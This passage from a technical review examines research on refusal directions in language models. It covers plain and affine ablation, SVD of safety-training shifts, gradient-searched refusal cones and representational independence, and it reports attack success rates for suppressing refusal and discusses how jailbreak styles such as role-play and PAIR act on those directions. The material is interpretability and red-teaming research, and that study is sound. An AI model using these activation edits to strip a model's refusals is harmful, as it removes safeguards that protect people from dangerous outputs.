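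The results for that model largely match what the 2024 objection would predict. After plain ablation, 86% of its responses still opened with a refusal, and the attack success rate was 10.3%. Correcting the direction reduced the share that opened with a refusal to 19% and raised the attack success rate to 56.7%. The offset raised the success rate by another 12.4 points, to about 69%. On Llama-3.1 8B, correcting the direction raised the success rate from 33.6% to 62.6%, but on the other six models it changed the rate by at most 2.6 points.

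On Gemma-2 9B, plain ablation made the text collapse into repetition on half of the prompts, and the corrected direction reduced this to 1%. Attack success stayed near 14%, since many answers still deflected the request even though they no longer opened with a refusal. The offset also prevented the collapse, but it changed more harmless answers. On the three models where the refusal direction overlapped most with the harmless average, the share of harmless answers it substantially rewrote was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with the corrected direction.

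Collapsed text also complicates the earlier comparisons. In a sample of 120 collapsed outputs from Gemma-2 9B, Llama Guard 3 classified 98.3% as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged only 1.7%. Siu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 in *COSMIC*, so they probably counted any gibberish produced by ablation as a successful attack.

Dang and Ngo restrict their claims to the last layer and don't present their work as a test of the affine edit in the middle of a network, where Marshall and colleagues applied it. Their results do show that zero can be a bad reference point in an ordinary transformer.

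### How an offset can look like a second dimension

Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, (a, b), where b is 2 for every prompt. Harmless prompts give (−3, 2), harmful prompts give (3, 2), and the model refuses when a + b is greater than 1. The difference in means is (6, 0), so the refusal direction points along the a-axis.

| Intervention on a harmful prompt | Activation | a + b | Outcome |
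|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 5 | Refuses |
| Ablating the first dimension | (0, 2) | 2 | Refuses |
| Ablating both dimensions | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Affine edit of the first dimension | (−3, 2) | −1 | Answers |

A researcher who only ablates would find that removing one dimension is not enough to stop refusal, but removing both is. However, b never changes, so it cannot carry any information about the request. Removing b helps only because doing so compensates for the wrong reference value of a. Ablating only the first dimension also makes the model refuse harmless prompts, because they too end up at (0, 2).

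The affine account is still one-dimensional, because the edit changes the activation only along r̂ and the offset is the same fixed number for every prompt. *SteeringSafety* cites Marshall and colleagues among the work suggesting that refusal occupies a multidimensional subspace, but their paper does not claim this.

The reference point could also affect the dimension counts of Wang and colleagues, because their ablation uses no offset. For Qwen2.5 3B, removing subspaces of three and five dimensions began to make the responses incoherent, which lowers the score. Some of that damage may come from entanglement with other abilities, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and some from removing what all prompts share. Repeating the ablations with the harmless average as the reference would help to separate these two causes.

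## Directions that appear during safety training, February 2025

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations on the same prompts before and after safety training. The difference-in-means method instead compares one model's activations on two kinds of prompt, such as safe and unsafe ones. Pan, Liu and colleagues argued that a direction found by contrasting safe and unsafe prompts adds up every signal that separates the two sets, so it may merge several features with different roles. If training shifts the activations in several distinct ways, studying those shifts might separate the features.

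### The training run

Pan and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse plainly harmful requests, and trained it further to refuse jailbreaks. Their training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, some of them disguised with known jailbreak methods, and 1,300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface. They tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). After training, the average StrongREJECT score across the jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

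The supervised model's training task is not entirely clear. According to the main text, the model learned to write refusals, but the appendix gives its target output as a label, safe or unsafe. If the appendix is right, "refusing" in those experiments is closer to flagging a prompt, and a direction that predicts this behavior might partly represent the word "unsafe".

### From shifts to directions

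Let x be an activation before training and T(x) the activation for the same prompt afterwards. For each layer, Pan and colleagues looked for the affine map that best predicts the second from the first:

T(x) ≈ Wx + b

W is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and "best" means the smallest average squared error. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, and b would be zero. The predicted shift is therefore

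T(x) − x ≈ (W − I)x + b

To break W − I into directions, they used the singular value decomposition (SVD). It finds the input direction that a matrix stretches most, then the one it stretches most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Each input direction v has an output direction u, which is where the matrix sends it, and a singular value σ, which is how much the matrix stretches it:

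(W − I)x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Suppose W − I turns (1, 0) into (0, 3) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). The input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with singular values 3 and 1. Ignoring b, the activation (2, 1) shifts by 2 × (0, 3) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 6). The shift is almost vertical, even though the input direction with the largest singular value is horizontal.

Pan and colleagues use the input directions, calling the first one in each layer the dominant component and the others non-dominant. An input direction shows which feature of the original activation determines the shift, not where the activation moves. Any shift that is the same for every prompt goes into b, so it doesn't appear among the components.

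The training set also has only 2,600 prompts, while each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers. With one activation per prompt, many different maps would fit the shifts perfectly, and the components depend on which map the fitting procedure returns.

### How many components the shift needs

The effective rank is the smallest number of components that accounts for a chosen share τ of the total, where each component counts by its squared singular value:

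(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ τ

In the example, the first component accounts for 90% of the total, so the effective rank is 1 if τ is 90% and 2 if τ is 95%.

After supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold Pan and colleagues tried. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, the effective rank was still rising at the last layer. According to the paper's slides, the team chose a threshold of 70% to focus on fewer than ten significant components, so the number of directions depends partly on the threshold chosen.

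They interpret the results in the early layers as a sign that training neither introduced nor strengthened any direction there. But effective rank measures how concentrated a change is, not its size, so a large change can also have a rank of 1. They attribute the difference at the last layer to the more varied outputs that DPO teaches. That seems plausible, since a model that only has to write one of two labels needs little more than one dimension just before its output.

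Low rank is also not specific to safety. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) measured how base models' activations change when developers turn them into chat models. The effective rank of this change on harmful prompts was 12 to 17, depending on the model. Ordinary contrasts, such as English versus French text, had effective ranks only about two to three times as high.

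### How well the dominant component predicts refusal

Pan and colleagues used an activation's position along the dominant component to predict whether the model would refuse. The accuracy was 99.7% on the harmless prompts, 93.6% on undisguised harmful requests and between 80.6% and 92.1% on four types of jailbreak. A probe, a direction trained on labelled examples, did better on some of these sets and worse on others. The probe worked even in the earliest layers, but the dominant component worked only from about layer 18.

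The SVD uses no labels, which makes this accuracy more impressive, although the training that produced the shift did use them. Suppressing the dominant component in a later layer left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse, so the component controls refusal as well as predicting it, at least for what this model learned.

In each layer, the team also picked the most accurate of the first 100 components. Its accuracy came closer to the probe's, although every component was nearly orthogonal to the probe. The team suggests that the probe is an aggregate of several safety features. But an aggregate of a few features would not be nearly orthogonal to each of them. If a probe is an equal mix of ten orthogonal directions, its cosine with each is about 0.32, and a cosine of 0.1 requires 100 directions. A simpler possibility is that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in many ways, so many unrelated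 directions can separate them.

### What the smaller components respond to

An SVD returns directions but does not identify what they represent. One common way to interpret a direction, the logit lens, lists the output tokens whose vectors most resemble it. Pan and colleagues argue that this method is unreliable here because these directions need not resemble the vectors for output tokens.

They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation instead. The original method takes a number the network computed and divides it among the inputs that contributed to it, working backwards one layer at a time and keeping the total constant. Their version takes the squared length of an activation's projection onto a chosen component and divides it among the prompt's tokens. If the projection has length 3, the tokens share 9 units, and those with the largest shares indicate what the component responds to.

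The table shows four components from one middle layer. The tokens come from a handwritten prompt that combines several jailbreak tricks with a request about divisive ideologies. The last column measures how much each component contributes to the dominant component of a later layer.

| Component | Tokens with high relevance | Interpretation | Contribution to the later dominant component |
|---|---|---|---|
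| First (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | Harmful subject | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical framing | −0.108 |
| Fifth | "Chat", "G", "PT" | Role-play | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | Imagined scenario with a demand to agree | 0.086 |

The evidence for these interpretations varies in strength. The tokens for hypothetical framing clearly fit that label, but the role-play label rests on the name ChatGPT, which the team associates with role-play because many role-play jailbreaks mention it. The interpretation of the sixth component has the best support because the team also intervened on that component. Its tokens match the style of PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. When the component was suppressed, the fine-tuned model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other jailbreaks.

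These interventions did little general damage. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 7.10 on everyday instructions for the original model and 6.59 after supervised training. It rose to 7.04 without the dominant component and to 7.32 without the sixth.

An SVD always returns orthogonal directions, so orthogonal components are not evidence that the features are separate. The components can also influence one another, because later layers mix them.

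### How they raise and lower the dominant component

According to the last column of the table, hypothetical framing lowers the later dominant component, which makes refusal less likely. Role-play and the demand to agree raise that component. Each effect is at most about a fifth the size of the earlier dominant component's contribution.

In the early layers, each component draws on several components of the layer before. In later layers, it draws mostly on its counterpart in that layer. Prediction accuracy levels off after layer 15, but the model's confidence in its predictions continues to grow. The later layers therefore seem mostly to strengthen a decision made in the earlier ones.

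These scores trace contributions through the network, which is weaker evidence than changing a component and observing the result. But Pan and colleagues also reported that suppressing most of the smaller components together weakened refusal of jailbreaks. They conclude that training partly taught the model to recognise the style of particular jailbreaks, a spurious correlation because a harmful request is just as harmful in another style.

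### Does a change in training show what the model uses?

Fine-tuning could shift activations in ways that have no effect on behaviour, even once training has converged. Pan and colleagues offer a proof that it can't. They argue that a useless component could be removed without making the model worse, which would contradict the assumption that training had reached a near-optimal model. There is no contradiction, because the models with and without the component are equally good, and training could end at either.

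Nakamura tested the same inference on a different training change, from base model to chat model. The Llama 3.1 8B chat model refused 97% of 100 harmful prompts. It refused 84% after the largest direction of change was ablated, 99% after the second largest was ablated, and 94% after any one of the next three was ablated. With 100 prompts, only the first of these results is clearly different from 97%. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the largest direction alone ended nearly all refusals. The size of a training shift does not reliably predict its effect on behaviour, so each direction must be tested with its own intervention.

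The dominant and sixth components meet that standard, but the labels for hypothetical framing and role-play still depend on which tokens were relevant. In the same month, Wollschläger and colleagues published a gradient-based search that avoids this problem by choosing directions for their effect on behaviour.

Pan and colleagues accept that their method can also miss features that existed before training, which the finished model may still use. Arditi and colleagues had found their refusal direction already present in base models. The model that Pan and colleagues started with already refused harmful requests, so their components describe what it learned from additional training on jailbreaks and may not describe how it refused before that.

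The base model's contribution to that mechanism is uncertain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took refusal directions from base models and ablated them in the corresponding chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base direction lowered the refusal score on harmful prompts only from 0.98 to 0.87, while ablating the chat model's own direction lowered it to zero. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base direction lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.13. The paper counts both as failures, though the Qwen result looks like a partial success.

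### One model and one training set

The analysis of components covers only one model. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, but for these they report only how quickly the models learned to refuse each jailbreak. Another training set might well have produced other components. For example, a model that had never trained on anything like PAIR prompts would probably not have a component for them.

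*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect this. It uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value (10/9 in the example above). The matrix of opening tokens has a stable rank of 1 if every refusal in the training set opens with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. In fine-tuning experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, more varied openings went with higher stable ranks in the activations and made ablating a single direction less effective. If this holds for larger models, the number of refusal directions depends partly on how the developer wrote the refusals.

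### One main axis and several modulators

Pan and colleagues describe one main axis for refusal, with several smaller directions that push an activation either way along it. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe through repeated training, lists their work among the findings that leave the single-direction account contested, but their results are closer to that account than this suggests.

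A small model with made-up weights shows how this could work. Let h stand for a harmful subject, r for role-play and f for hypothetical framing, and suppose the dominant component late in the network is

d = h + 0.2r − 0.2f

The model refuses when d is greater than 1. It refuses a role-play jailbreak with h = 0.9 and r = 1, because d is 1.1. Without the role-play component, d is 0.9 and the model answers. The model refuses a blunt request with h = 1.5 with or without that component. Several directions can therefore change the outcome, but setting d to zero ends all refusals, so removing one direction is enough, as Arditi and colleagues had claimed.

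On this account, the dominant component should have moved towards its usual values on harmless prompts when Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller components and refusal weakened, but it moved away from those values. Suppressing so many components at once may have pushed the activations outside the range that later layers normally handle. Another possible explanation is that some of the smaller components affect refusal without going through the dominant one, in which case a single axis would not fully describe what the model learned.

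## Cones of refusal directions, February 2025

Arditi and colleagues and Pan and colleagues each found directions first and then tested their effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues instead specified what adding or ablating a refusal direction should do, then searched the activation space for directions with those effects. They found cones of such directions and presented them at ICML 2025 as evidence that refusal has a more complex structure than a single direction.

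### Two properties and three aims

Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction r to have two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling.** Adding a larger multiple of r to the activations should make the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting more of it should make refusal less likely.
- **Surgical ablation.** Ablating r should make the model answer harmful prompts that it previously refused, without changing its normal behaviour on harmless ones.

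They search by gradient descent. The search starts from a random vector, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and works out which small change to the vector would reduce this error fastest. It makes that change and repeats the process until the error stops falling. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The error is a weighted sum of three terms:

error = answer term + refusal term + retention term

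The answer term is large if the model, with r ablated, is unlikely to produce a target answer to a harmful prompt. The refusal term is large if the model, with r added, is unlikely to produce a target refusal of a harmless prompt. Both use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each target token. The retention term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without the ablation.

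The refusal term uses only one steering strength, so the search doesn't directly enforce monotonic scaling. The team checked this property afterwards by steering Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths.

On Llama 3 8B, attack success was above 80% for a wide range of balances between the first two terms. But ablating a direction trained only to induce refusal gave an attack success rate of 20%. A direction can therefore be good at causing refusals even though removing it does little to stop them.

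### Comparison with difference in means

The team tested the method on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. As a baseline, they computed a difference in means from the same enlarged set of prompts.

The optimised directions were not much better than the difference in means at suppressing refusal. Averaged over the seven models, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench was 72% for both under ablation. Under subtraction, it was 70% for the optimised directions and 66% for the difference in means. The optimised directions more clearly reduced side effects, particularly on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues had seen scores fall.

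| Model | Unedited | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The average loss falls from 5.6 points to 3.1. Wollschläger and colleagues report a 40% improvement, which is the average of the seven relative reductions.

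This partly answers a question left open in 2024, whether removing refusal must lower TruthfulQA scores. At least some of the drop is avoidable, because the optimised directions suppress refusal about as well and lower scores less. The retention term penalised changes on everyday instructions, not on TruthfulQA questions, so the search did not simply fit the benchmark. Scores still fell in all seven models.

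The search also lets researchers choose the layer. With difference in means, most candidates in the Qwen 2.5 models had side effects that were too large, and in Qwen 2.5 7B only one combination of layer and token position passed the selection tests.

### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions in which every direction has both properties. They define an N-dimensional cone as

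R = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0}

leaving out the zero vector, which has no direction. The basis vectors b₁ to b_N have length 1, are orthogonal to one another and form the edges of the cone. The weights λ say how much of each edge goes into the mixture. They must be non-negative because adding the opposite of a refusal direction works against refusal.

After every step, the search makes the cone's edges orthogonal again by subtracting from each one its overlap with the others. Otherwise, it could find one good direction and return five slightly different copies, which would technically span five dimensions but form a very narrow cone and add almost nothing to the original finding.

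Even if every edge works, a mixture of them might not, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. At every step, the search therefore measures the error on random directions inside the cone as well as on the edges. The team included the edges because they are the cone's boundary and tend to fail first. The team drew the random directions uniformly by angle, because taking random weighted averages of the edges and rescaling them to length 1 would have produced too many directions close to the edges.

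### Results by dimension and model size

The team trained cones of increasing dimension and drew 256 random directions from each. They ablated each direction separately and measured the attack success rate. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

The directions in a five-dimensional cone did not all work equally well. Across the Qwen 2.5 models, the weakest sampled directions got significantly worse as the dimension rose. In Gemma 2 2B, this decline became severe at five dimensions, and the team suggests that the model does not support a cone that large. Taken literally, the definition requires every direction in the cone to control refusal, so the claim of five dimensions in every model is rather generous.

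The selection procedure adds to this ambiguity. Wollschläger and colleagues looked among the last 20 steps of the search for a set of edges that all worked. If there was none, they kept the set whose sampled directions worked best. The procedure therefore returns a cone of any requested dimension, and readers must still judge whether its weakest directions are good enough. The paper gives no cut-off for this.

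As the cone's dimension increased, performance fell faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones. TUM's project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, concludes that larger models have higher-dimensional cones. The paper suggests that this is because activations in the 14-billion-parameter model have 5,120 numbers, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which leaves more room for orthogonal directions.

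The larger number of dimensions alone seems unlikely to be the reason, since a space of 1,536 dimensions already has room for 1,536 orthogonal directions. The larger models also have more layers and may represent refusal more redundantly, or the search may work better on them. The comparison covers four sizes of Qwen 2.5, which is enough to show a pattern in that family but not to explain it. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, later ran the same search on Qwen models alongside methods that need less compute.

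Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. When the team added sampled directions to the Qwen models' activations instead of ablating them, most directions still induced refusal, even in high-dimensional cones. The number of dimensions in a cone therefore depends on whether one tests for inducing refusal or suppressing it.

The team also tested whether different directions in a cone work on different prompts. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B, ablated each one and kept the most successful response to each prompt. For comparison, they used a single optimised direction and generated the same number of responses with random variation in word choice. The cone did better with few samples, but this advantage disappeared with more.

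In the same model, when the team kept only the best response, the success rate rose with the dimension of the cone up to four, then levelled off. They take this as a sign that the model supports no more than four dimensions. But the search may have missed a fifth, and the team say that other regions that control refusal may exist.

### What one linear readout could explain

Suppose at some layer, refusal depends only on the dot product of the activation with one fixed direction, called the readout. More than one direction can then pass both the ablation and addition tests, as in the small model with the rule a + b > 4. These directions can even be orthogonal.

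A hypothetical model has activations of three numbers and refuses whenever the first number is greater than 2. A typical harmful prompt gives (4, 8, 0) and a typical harmless one gives (1, 8, 0). The second number is large for every prompt but does not affect refusal. The difference in means is (3, 0, 0).

The table shows the first number after each intervention. Each added direction is scaled to length 3, the length of the difference in means.

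| Direction | Harmful prompt after ablation | Harmless prompt after addition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the readout | 0, answers | 4, refuses |
| (4, 3, 5) | 0.8, answers | 2.7, refuses |
| (4, 3, −5) | 0.8, answers | 2.7, refuses |
| (4, 3, 0) | −2.4, answers | 3.4, refuses |
| (2, −1, 0) | 4, refuses | 3.7, refuses |

The directions (4, 3, 5) and (4, 3, −5) are orthogonal, since 16 + 9 − 25 = 0. Each passes both tests, as does every non-negative mixture of them, including (4, 3, 0). They are the edges of a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though refusal in the model depends on one number. Subtracting one edge from the other gives (0, 0, 10), which has no effect on refusal in either test.

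The last row reproduces the Llama 3 8B result on a small scale. Adding (2, −1, 0) causes a refusal because the direction overlaps with the readout. Ablating it does nothing because the harmful activation has no component along it (8 − 8 = 0). For ablation to work, a direction must overlap with both the readout and the activation.

On this account, the weakest directions should also get worse as the dimension rises. The squared cosines between the readout and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so if there are N edges, at least one must have a cosine of 1/√N or less with the readout. That is 0.71 for two edges, 0.50 for four and 0.45 for five. Mixtures in the middle of the cone can be much closer to the readout, so the edges should fail first, as the team observed. We would expect a declining lower bound even with a single readout, so the decline is not by itself evidence of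 several mechanisms.

The example depends partly on where zero lies. Ablating (4, 3, 5) works because it removes much of the second number, which all prompts share, and lowers the first number in the process. An affine edit along the same direction, with the harmless prompt as its reference, would lower the first number only from 4 to 3.04, and the model would still refuse. The same edit along the difference in means would lower it to 1, and the model would answer. Wollschläger and colleagues used ordinary ablation, so repeating their search with affine edits would be a useful test. The retention term gives some protection against directions that work by removing the shared component, but only if later layers use that component on harmless prompts.

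Some evidence from real models fits a single readout well, at least when vectors are added. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines steering vectors for other traits, such as sycophancy, in six models. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the vector pointed away from the refusal direction and less often when it pointed towards it. The refusal direction therefore predicts a good deal about how many other vectors affect attack success, although this correlation doesn't rule out additional mechanisms.

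Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a more general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, a model's output depends on a steering vector v only through Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and researchers who see only that effect can't tell which of them the model uses. If the output is a single refusal score, all but one of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on it to a first approximation, so very many vectors would fit the same observations.

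Their experiments covered traits such as politeness and formality, not refusal. Adding random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors in two models changed the traits of the output only negligibly. Two steering vectors for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine of −0.54 and still gave similar results. This is surprising on a linear account, in which vectors that point in roughly opposite directions should usually have opposite effects. It would make more sense if neither vector had much effect, so this example is less convincing than the mathematical argument.

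The advantage of sampling from the Gemma cone is evidence against a single readout, though not strong evidence. If only one number mattered, the direction that lowers it most effectively should end refusal on nearly all prompts, and having others to choose from should help little. But the StrongREJECT judge scores answer quality as well as refusal, and ablating different directions may simply produce more varied answers. A stronger test would be to find a direction that controls refusal but is orthogonal to the readout. However, a real model's readout is unknown and need not be the difference in means.

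### Directions that the model may not use

Gradient descent searches only for a direction that minimizes the error function, so the direction it finds may control refusal when a researcher intervenes on it but have no role in how the model normally refuses.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen with activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. A misleading direction can combine a disconnected part, which varies with the input but does not affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant.

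*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) discusses a small model from that paper. An input t gives the activation (t, 0, t), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, meaning it is normally 0, so the model normally uses only the third. If we patch the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run with t = 2 into a run with t = 0, the activation becomes (1, 1, 0). The output becomes 2, the same as if we had replaced the whole input, even though the patch didn't change the third number.

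The surgical ablation requirement rules out a purely dormant direction with a value of zero, because ablating a direction changes nothing if activations have no component along it. A mixture could still pass, as could a direction along which all prompts have the same large component.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that the training objective affects how far a learned direction moves the output. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect until the target is practically certain. In one small Qwen model, a direction trained with cross-entropy on movie reviews moved the output about three times as far as replacing the entire activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire activation.

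The answer and refusal terms of the cone search also use cross-entropy, so the same concern applies to them in principle. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that under certain conditions a difference in means should show no such excess, to a first approximation, while a direction trained for a larger effect should. But they tested patching in base models, not ablation or steering in chat models, and they warn that their numbers don't carry over. They leave open whether an edit trained to remove a behaviour could work through a route the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour.

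Labunets links orthogonal refusal directions to the gradients that change a model during refusal training, which gives some reason to expect that the model has several refusal directions before anyone searches for them. It is therefore plausible that the search recovers real structure, but this does not establish that a particular cone edge is part of it.

If a direction works, someone with access to the activations can use it to suppress refusal, but explaining how the model refuses also requires evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which describes a method for keeping models safe during further training, tracks how activations on harmful prompts move relative to the original model's refusal cone. This tracking is most informative if the cone describes something the model normally uses.

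### One set of target responses

Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate target responses for the search. They ablated it to get answers to harmful prompts and added it to get refusals of harmless ones. Each target answer was only 30 tokens long, so the answer term measures how a response starts, not whether the model gives a complete answer.

The researchers acknowledge that training all directions on the same targets may make it harder for the search to find fully distinct mechanisms. A direction that ends refusal but makes the model begin its answers differently would score worse than one that reproduces the wording produced by the difference-in-means direction. The search therefore favours directions whose effects resemble those of the difference-in-means direction. These directions may well be different ways to influence the same later computation.

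This bias could also make the search miss mechanisms, so the true number of refusal directions might be higher. The team suggest using more varied targets, or rewarding a direction by a judge's score instead of its match to a fixed text. If targets from an unrelated source produced similar cones, the choice of examples would be a less likely explanation for them.

### Five dimensions out of thousands

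The smallest Qwen model's activations have 1,536 dimensions and the largest model's have 5,120, so five dimensions are about 0.3% and 0.1% of the total, respectively. Even within the five-dimensional subspace that the edges span, the cone contains only 1/32 of the directions, because all five weights must be non-negative. On this evidence, the known directions that control refusal occupy a very small part of the space.

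In a perfect cone, ablating any one direction would be enough to end refusal, so one would not have to remove all five. The cones are therefore evidence against a unique refusal direction, but not against the narrower claim from 2024. They also leave open whether the edges act through separate mechanisms, and Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter test for this, called representational independence.

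## Orthogonal directions that are not independent, February 2025

The edges of a refusal cone are orthogonal, and researchers often take a right angle between two directions as a sign that they work separately. For a single activation this is correct. If r and v both have length 1 and r · v = 0, then

r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x

so ablating v leaves the component along r exactly as it was. But the model goes on computing after the ablation, and the equation doesn't constrain what later layers do.

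### How a later layer links two orthogonal directions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), and a layer adds a to b if a is positive and otherwise leaves b unchanged.

The layer turns (2, 1) into (2, 3). If we ablate the first number beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and adds nothing to the second number, which stays at 1. The two directions are at right angles throughout, yet ablating the first removes two thirds of the model's later component along the second.

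This dependence is one-way, since ablating the second number leaves the first at 2. It also varies with the prompt. If the activation is (−2, 1), the first number has no positive part to pass on, so ablating it doesn't change the second.

Suppose the model refuses whenever the second number is above 2 after this layer. It refuses the prompt that gives (2, 1), and it stops refusing if we ablate either number. But the model has only one route to refusal, and the first number affects refusal only by changing the second.

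### Two refusal directions that weaken each other

To see whether this happens in a real model, Wollschläger and colleagues used their gradient search to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 128 harmful prompts and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer. Then they ablated one direction and measured the other's cosine similarity again.

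Each ablation weakened the other direction in the later layers. The team also tested other models on a larger set of harmful requests and found that ablating orthogonal refusal directions strongly affected the difference in means.

Each direction may help produce the other, as the first number does in the example. Alternatively, both could contribute to a later signal, something like a decision to refuse, which then writes along both directions. In that case, suppressing refusal by any route would weaken both. This second explanation fits the earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that the refusal direction faded when an adversarial suffix stopped the model from refusing. The cosine measurements alone can't show which explanation is right.

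### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions λ and μ representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(xₗ, λ) = cos(xₗ without μ, λ)

cos(xₗ, μ) = cos(xₗ without λ, μ)

Here xₗ is the activation in an ordinary run, and "xₗ without μ" is the activation at the same layer in a run with μ ablated. In the ablated run, each layer adds its update to activations that already lack μ, and μ is then removed again. The definition therefore covers indirect effects through the layers in between, which orthogonality does not.

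To find such directions, the team added a penalty to the error that their search minimises. If r is the direction the search is adjusting and v is an existing direction, the penalty is the average over layers of

[cos(xₗ, r) − cos(xₗ without v, r)]² + [cos(xₗ, v) − cos(xₗ without r, v)]²

If ablating v lowers the cosine for r from 0.3 to 0.2 at some layer, the first term at that layer is 0.01. Because the difference is squared, a rise counts as much as a fall. Rises matter because suppressing one feature can sometimes activate a backup feature, which would also be a form of dependence.

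They first looked for a direction independent of the difference in means, then for one independent of both the difference in means and the first direction, and so on, adding a separate penalty for each earlier direction. Results varied a lot between runs, so at each step they trained five candidates and kept the one whose ablation best suppressed refusal.

### What the search found

The search found several such directions, with attack success rates well above those of random vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 36% for the first direction in one experiment, about half the average for the difference-in-means direction.

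Success fell further with each new direction. The team offers two explanations. The growing list of constraints may make the search harder, or the model may have only a limited number of independent directions. The falling success rates are compatible with both explanations, which have different implications for how many dimensions refusal has.

In Gemma 2 2B, the team also ablated several of the directions together. The success rate rose with each added direction. With four or more, it exceeded the rate for the difference in means, although gains beyond four were small. By contrast, ablating several differences in means from different layers worked no better than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

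The comparison with several differences in means is a useful but fairly weak test. If those directions nearly coincide from layer to layer, ablating several of them removes little more than ablating one. A stronger test would ablate the difference in means together with either the independent directions or the same number of orthogonal directions that fail the independence test, and compare the results.

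The team also found that text inputs can suppress one of these directions without direct edits to the activations.

These results count against the simplest single-direction account, in which later layers read refusal only from the component along the difference in means. If that were true, ablating a direction could not stop a refusal without changing this component. But ablating some directions apparently stops refusals while leaving the component almost unchanged, at least on a fair share of prompts. The later layers must then read something else as well, unless the small changes that the penalty allows are enough to explain the effect.

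### Independent directions with a common reader

Two directions can be representationally independent and still belong to the same mechanism, because a single later component could read both. For example, a model's activation could have three numbers, with no layer passing information between them, so that ablating one leaves the other two unchanged. A final component could then add the three numbers, with the model refusing if the sum is above 4.

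| Harmful prompt | No ablation | One number ablated | Two ablated | Three ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 6, refuses | 4, answers | 2, answers | 0, answers |
| (3, 3, 3) | 9, refuses | 6, refuses | 3, answers | 0, answers |
| (5, 5, 5) | 15, refuses | 10, refuses | 5, refuses | 0, answers |

The success rate rises from zero to one third, then two thirds, then all of the prompts. This resembles the steady rise in Gemma 2 2B, but the toy model has one rule for refusing and one component that applies it. So joint ablation shows that each direction contributes to refusal, but not that the contributions stay separate until the model produces its answer.

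Two directions that both control refusal cannot be independent throughout the network, because both change the same opening words of the response. Wollschläger and colleagues encountered this in practice and left about the last tenth of the layers out of the penalty, because applying it there constrained the model's output too much. They therefore enforced independence only up to a late stage of the network, which is still informative but weaker than independence as defined.

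### Cosine as a measure of presence

The cosine similarity between an activation and a direction depends on the activation's length as well as its component along that direction. In the two-number example, the layer produced (2, 3) without ablation and (0, 1) with the first number ablated. The second number fell from 3 to 1, but the activation's cosine similarity with the second direction rose from 0.83 to 1 because the first number was now 0.

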